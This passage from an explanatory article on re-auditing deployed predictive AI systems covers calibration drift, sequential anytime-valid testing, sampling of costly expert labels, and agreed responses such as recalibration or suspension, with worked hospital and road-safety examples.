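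Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before ranking did. This is clearest for systems A and B, whose AUC had barely moved after six months, and less clear for system D, whose AUC had already fallen by 0.03. Changes in slope and AUC are also on different scales, so the larger number isn't necessarily the more serious problem.

In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse in periods when more inputs were missing. Changes in patients' demographics had no clear association with calibration in any of them. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. An auditor can count missing inputs the same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks.

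The missing data may explain only part of the decline. Systems A and B prompted staff to act, and successfully treating the patients with the highest scores would by itself lower both the slope and the AUC. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a system's influence on outcomes can distort later audits. The study can't separate the two explanations. All four systems also belong to one organization, so the decline may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

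### Finding out what changed

To make a later audit comparable, the auditor should keep a fixed set of logged inputs, the system's original outputs for them, the audit model, and the exact label definition. The operator should log every software release and sensor repair. The auditor can then look for each kind of change while holding other things fixed.

| What may have changed | Comparison |
|---|---|
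| The system | Outputs of the old and new versions for the same stored inputs |
| The population | Results for the two periods, using one version and only properly working sensors |
| The sensors | Share of missing readings, and agreement with an independent sensor |
| The audit model | Its old and new predictions for the same stored cases |

Suppose that an invented road system warned of 74% of crashes in its first year and 70% in its second, after an update. The update seems to have made it worse. But the operator reruns both versions on the inputs from both years, with the same number of warnings each time:

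| | First-year crashes | Second-year crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 74% | 64% |
| New version | 80% | 70% |

The new version is six points better in both years, and the crashes became ten points harder to predict. This assumes that the warnings had little effect on which crashes happened. The frozen audit model can help explain the ten-point change. If its success rate also fell by about ten points, the cause is probably the traffic or the sensors. The auditor can then repeat the comparison using only hours when every detector was working. If the fall disappears, the sensors are the likely cause.

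Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these two kinds of change by asking which cases had the outcome, given how many did. Suppose a model gives one hour four times the odds of a crash that it gives another, and exactly one of the two hours has a crash. If *β* is the calibration slope, the chance that it was the riskier hour is

$$\frac{4^{\beta}}{4^{\beta}+1}$$

This is 80% when *β* is 1 and 67% when *β* is 0.5. If the odds of every crash rise or fall by the same factor, that factor cancels out, so the formula doesn't contain the base rate.

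Xu applied the method to American mortgages, predicting which borrowers would repay early. In simulations that kept the slope fixed, the month-to-month variance in a regularly retrained model's AUC was still 78% of that in the real data (plausible range 57% to 100%). A hospital or road operator that investigated every monthly dip in the AUC might therefore spend most of its time on dips that don't reflect a change in the slope.

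The auditor's own tools can change too, especially if an AI model run by another company produces the labels from crash reports or patients' notes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied this problem in language models that grade a product's answers. Li kept a fixed set of human-graded answers and regularly had the current grading model grade them again. Changes in the product can't affect those old answers, so a shift in their grades suggests that the grader has changed. When Li replaced one version of the grader with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

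The check on the grader has to be fast, because a change in the grader can set off the product alarm before the check detects it. For the same reason, Li's method waits for a set period after an alarm before attributing it to the product. With stricter grading instructions, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

An auditor who tests new data every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95¹² is 0.46. Testing all the data collected so far at each check gives fewer false alarms, but the chance of at least one still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and keeps rising with more checks. When Li applied a common test to the grader after every new observation, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

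Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use tests that remain valid however often the auditor looks. The idea is to bet against the operator's claim. Suppose the operator says that a system warns of at least 80% of crashes, and the auditor suspects that the true figure is 60%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each crash, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the result if the figure is 60%, divided by its probability if the figure is 80%:

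$$\text{warned: } \frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{missed: } \frac{0.4}{0.2}=2$$

If the true figure is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the system does better than 80%, the auditor can expect to lose. In both cases, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every crash and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20. Six missed crashes out of ten would be enough, because 2⁶ × 0.75⁴ is 20.25. If the true figure were 60%, reaching 20 would take about 30 crashes on average.

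The guarantee applies only if the claim holds for each crash regardless of what happened before it, so the auditor may again need to count related misses, such as those on one icy morning, as one result.

A bet that starts too early is slow to detect a later fault. If the system warns of the first 20 crashes, the stake drops to 0.003, and it would then take 13 misses in a row for the stake to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the stake over many possible starting points. An auditor could divide the stake into twelve equal parts and start betting with one each month. Eight misses in a row from the start of any of those months would then be enough for the total to reach 20.

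A test that can be stopped at any time has less power to detect a real difference than one run once at the end. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies such a test to an old trial with 100 patients in each group, where 7% of one group and 1% of the other died. The stake peaked at 15.3, short of the 40 needed at the stricter 2.5% level the paper uses. That peak is equivalent to a *p* of 0.065, whereas an ordinary exact test run once at the end gives about 0.03. An auditor who plans only four checks a year may do better with ordinary tests, each at the 1.25% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over the year at or below 5%.

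### Sampling costly labels

If experts have to read a patient's notes or watch a video to establish the outcome, a repeat audit can't label every case. The auditor can combine a cheap label for every case with expert labels for a random sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{cheap rate in all cases} + (\text{expert rate} - \text{cheap rate})_{\text{in the sample}}$$

Suppose that billing codes show sepsis after 12% of 1,000 alerts. Doctors review a random 100 of the 1,000 alerts and find 15 sepsis cases, while the codes show 11. The estimated sepsis rate is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%. If the doctors and the codes disagreed about six of the 100 patients, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the doctors' sample alone. The estimate is valid even if the codes are biased, as long as the doctors' sample is random.

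The sample should cover each important group separately. In Li's experiments, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, even with expensive labels for 30% of the cases. Testing each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates. An auditor could label every case where the system and the audit model disagree and one in 20 of the rest, then count each labeled case from the rest as 20 cases when estimating overall rates.

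The auditor can also choose the next cases to label based on the results so far. Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from patients' notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their method learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and in some experiments it needed only about 20 labels to reach a conclusion. The method looks for groups where a system is weak now, but it doesn't show whether the system has got worse. The auditor also can't use a sample chosen this way to estimate average accuracy without correction.

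### What each result should trigger

Before the first repeat audit, the operator and the auditor should agree on how to respond to the results, including who has the authority to switch the system off.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No alarm, and enough incidents to rule out a serious decline | No action until the next audit |
| No alarm, but too few incidents to rule one out | Keep the system as it is and collect more data |
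| More inputs missing or late, with outcomes not yet known | Further inquiry, starting with the data feed |
| Base rate changed, ranking unchanged | Recalibrate the probabilities, or change the threshold on a raw score |
| Calibration slope has fallen | Further inquiry into the link between score and outcome |
| New version ranks the same cases worse | Return to the old version |
| System ranks cases no better than a crude model, after allowing for the effect of its warnings | Suspend |

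Xu recommends the same division between correcting the level and reviewing the model. In the mortgage data from 2016 onwards, the test of the level raised an alarm for both a retrained model and a frozen one, while the main test for a fall in the slope raised none. A more sensitive test detected a decline in the frozen model's slope in April 2018, which the main test had missed.

An operator can often either recalibrate the system or change its threshold. If the system outputs probabilities and the consequences of errors justify a warning at 10% risk, the operator should correct the probabilities and leave the threshold at 10%. With a raw score like Epic's, the operator has to find the new score that corresponds to a 10% risk. A higher threshold may also be sensible if staff can no longer handle the number of alerts, but the operator should state how many more cases the system will miss.

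Kopanitsa argues that operators should sometimes suspend a system before outcomes confirm the problem. This makes sense for an obvious fault, such as a hospital monitor that has stopped receiving blood pressure readings. For smaller changes, nobody has established how much missing data justifies suspension, so each operator has to set its own limit.

A fall in apparent accuracy is a weaker reason to suspend the system, because successful warnings can cause it, as the drop in deaths at RWJBarnabas Health showed. The operator should first check the system on cases its warnings couldn't have affected, and compare the likely harm of keeping it with that of whatever would replace it. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run these models silently before using them on patients. An operator can run a repaired system silently too, and switch its warnings back on only once it passes the test it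 failed.
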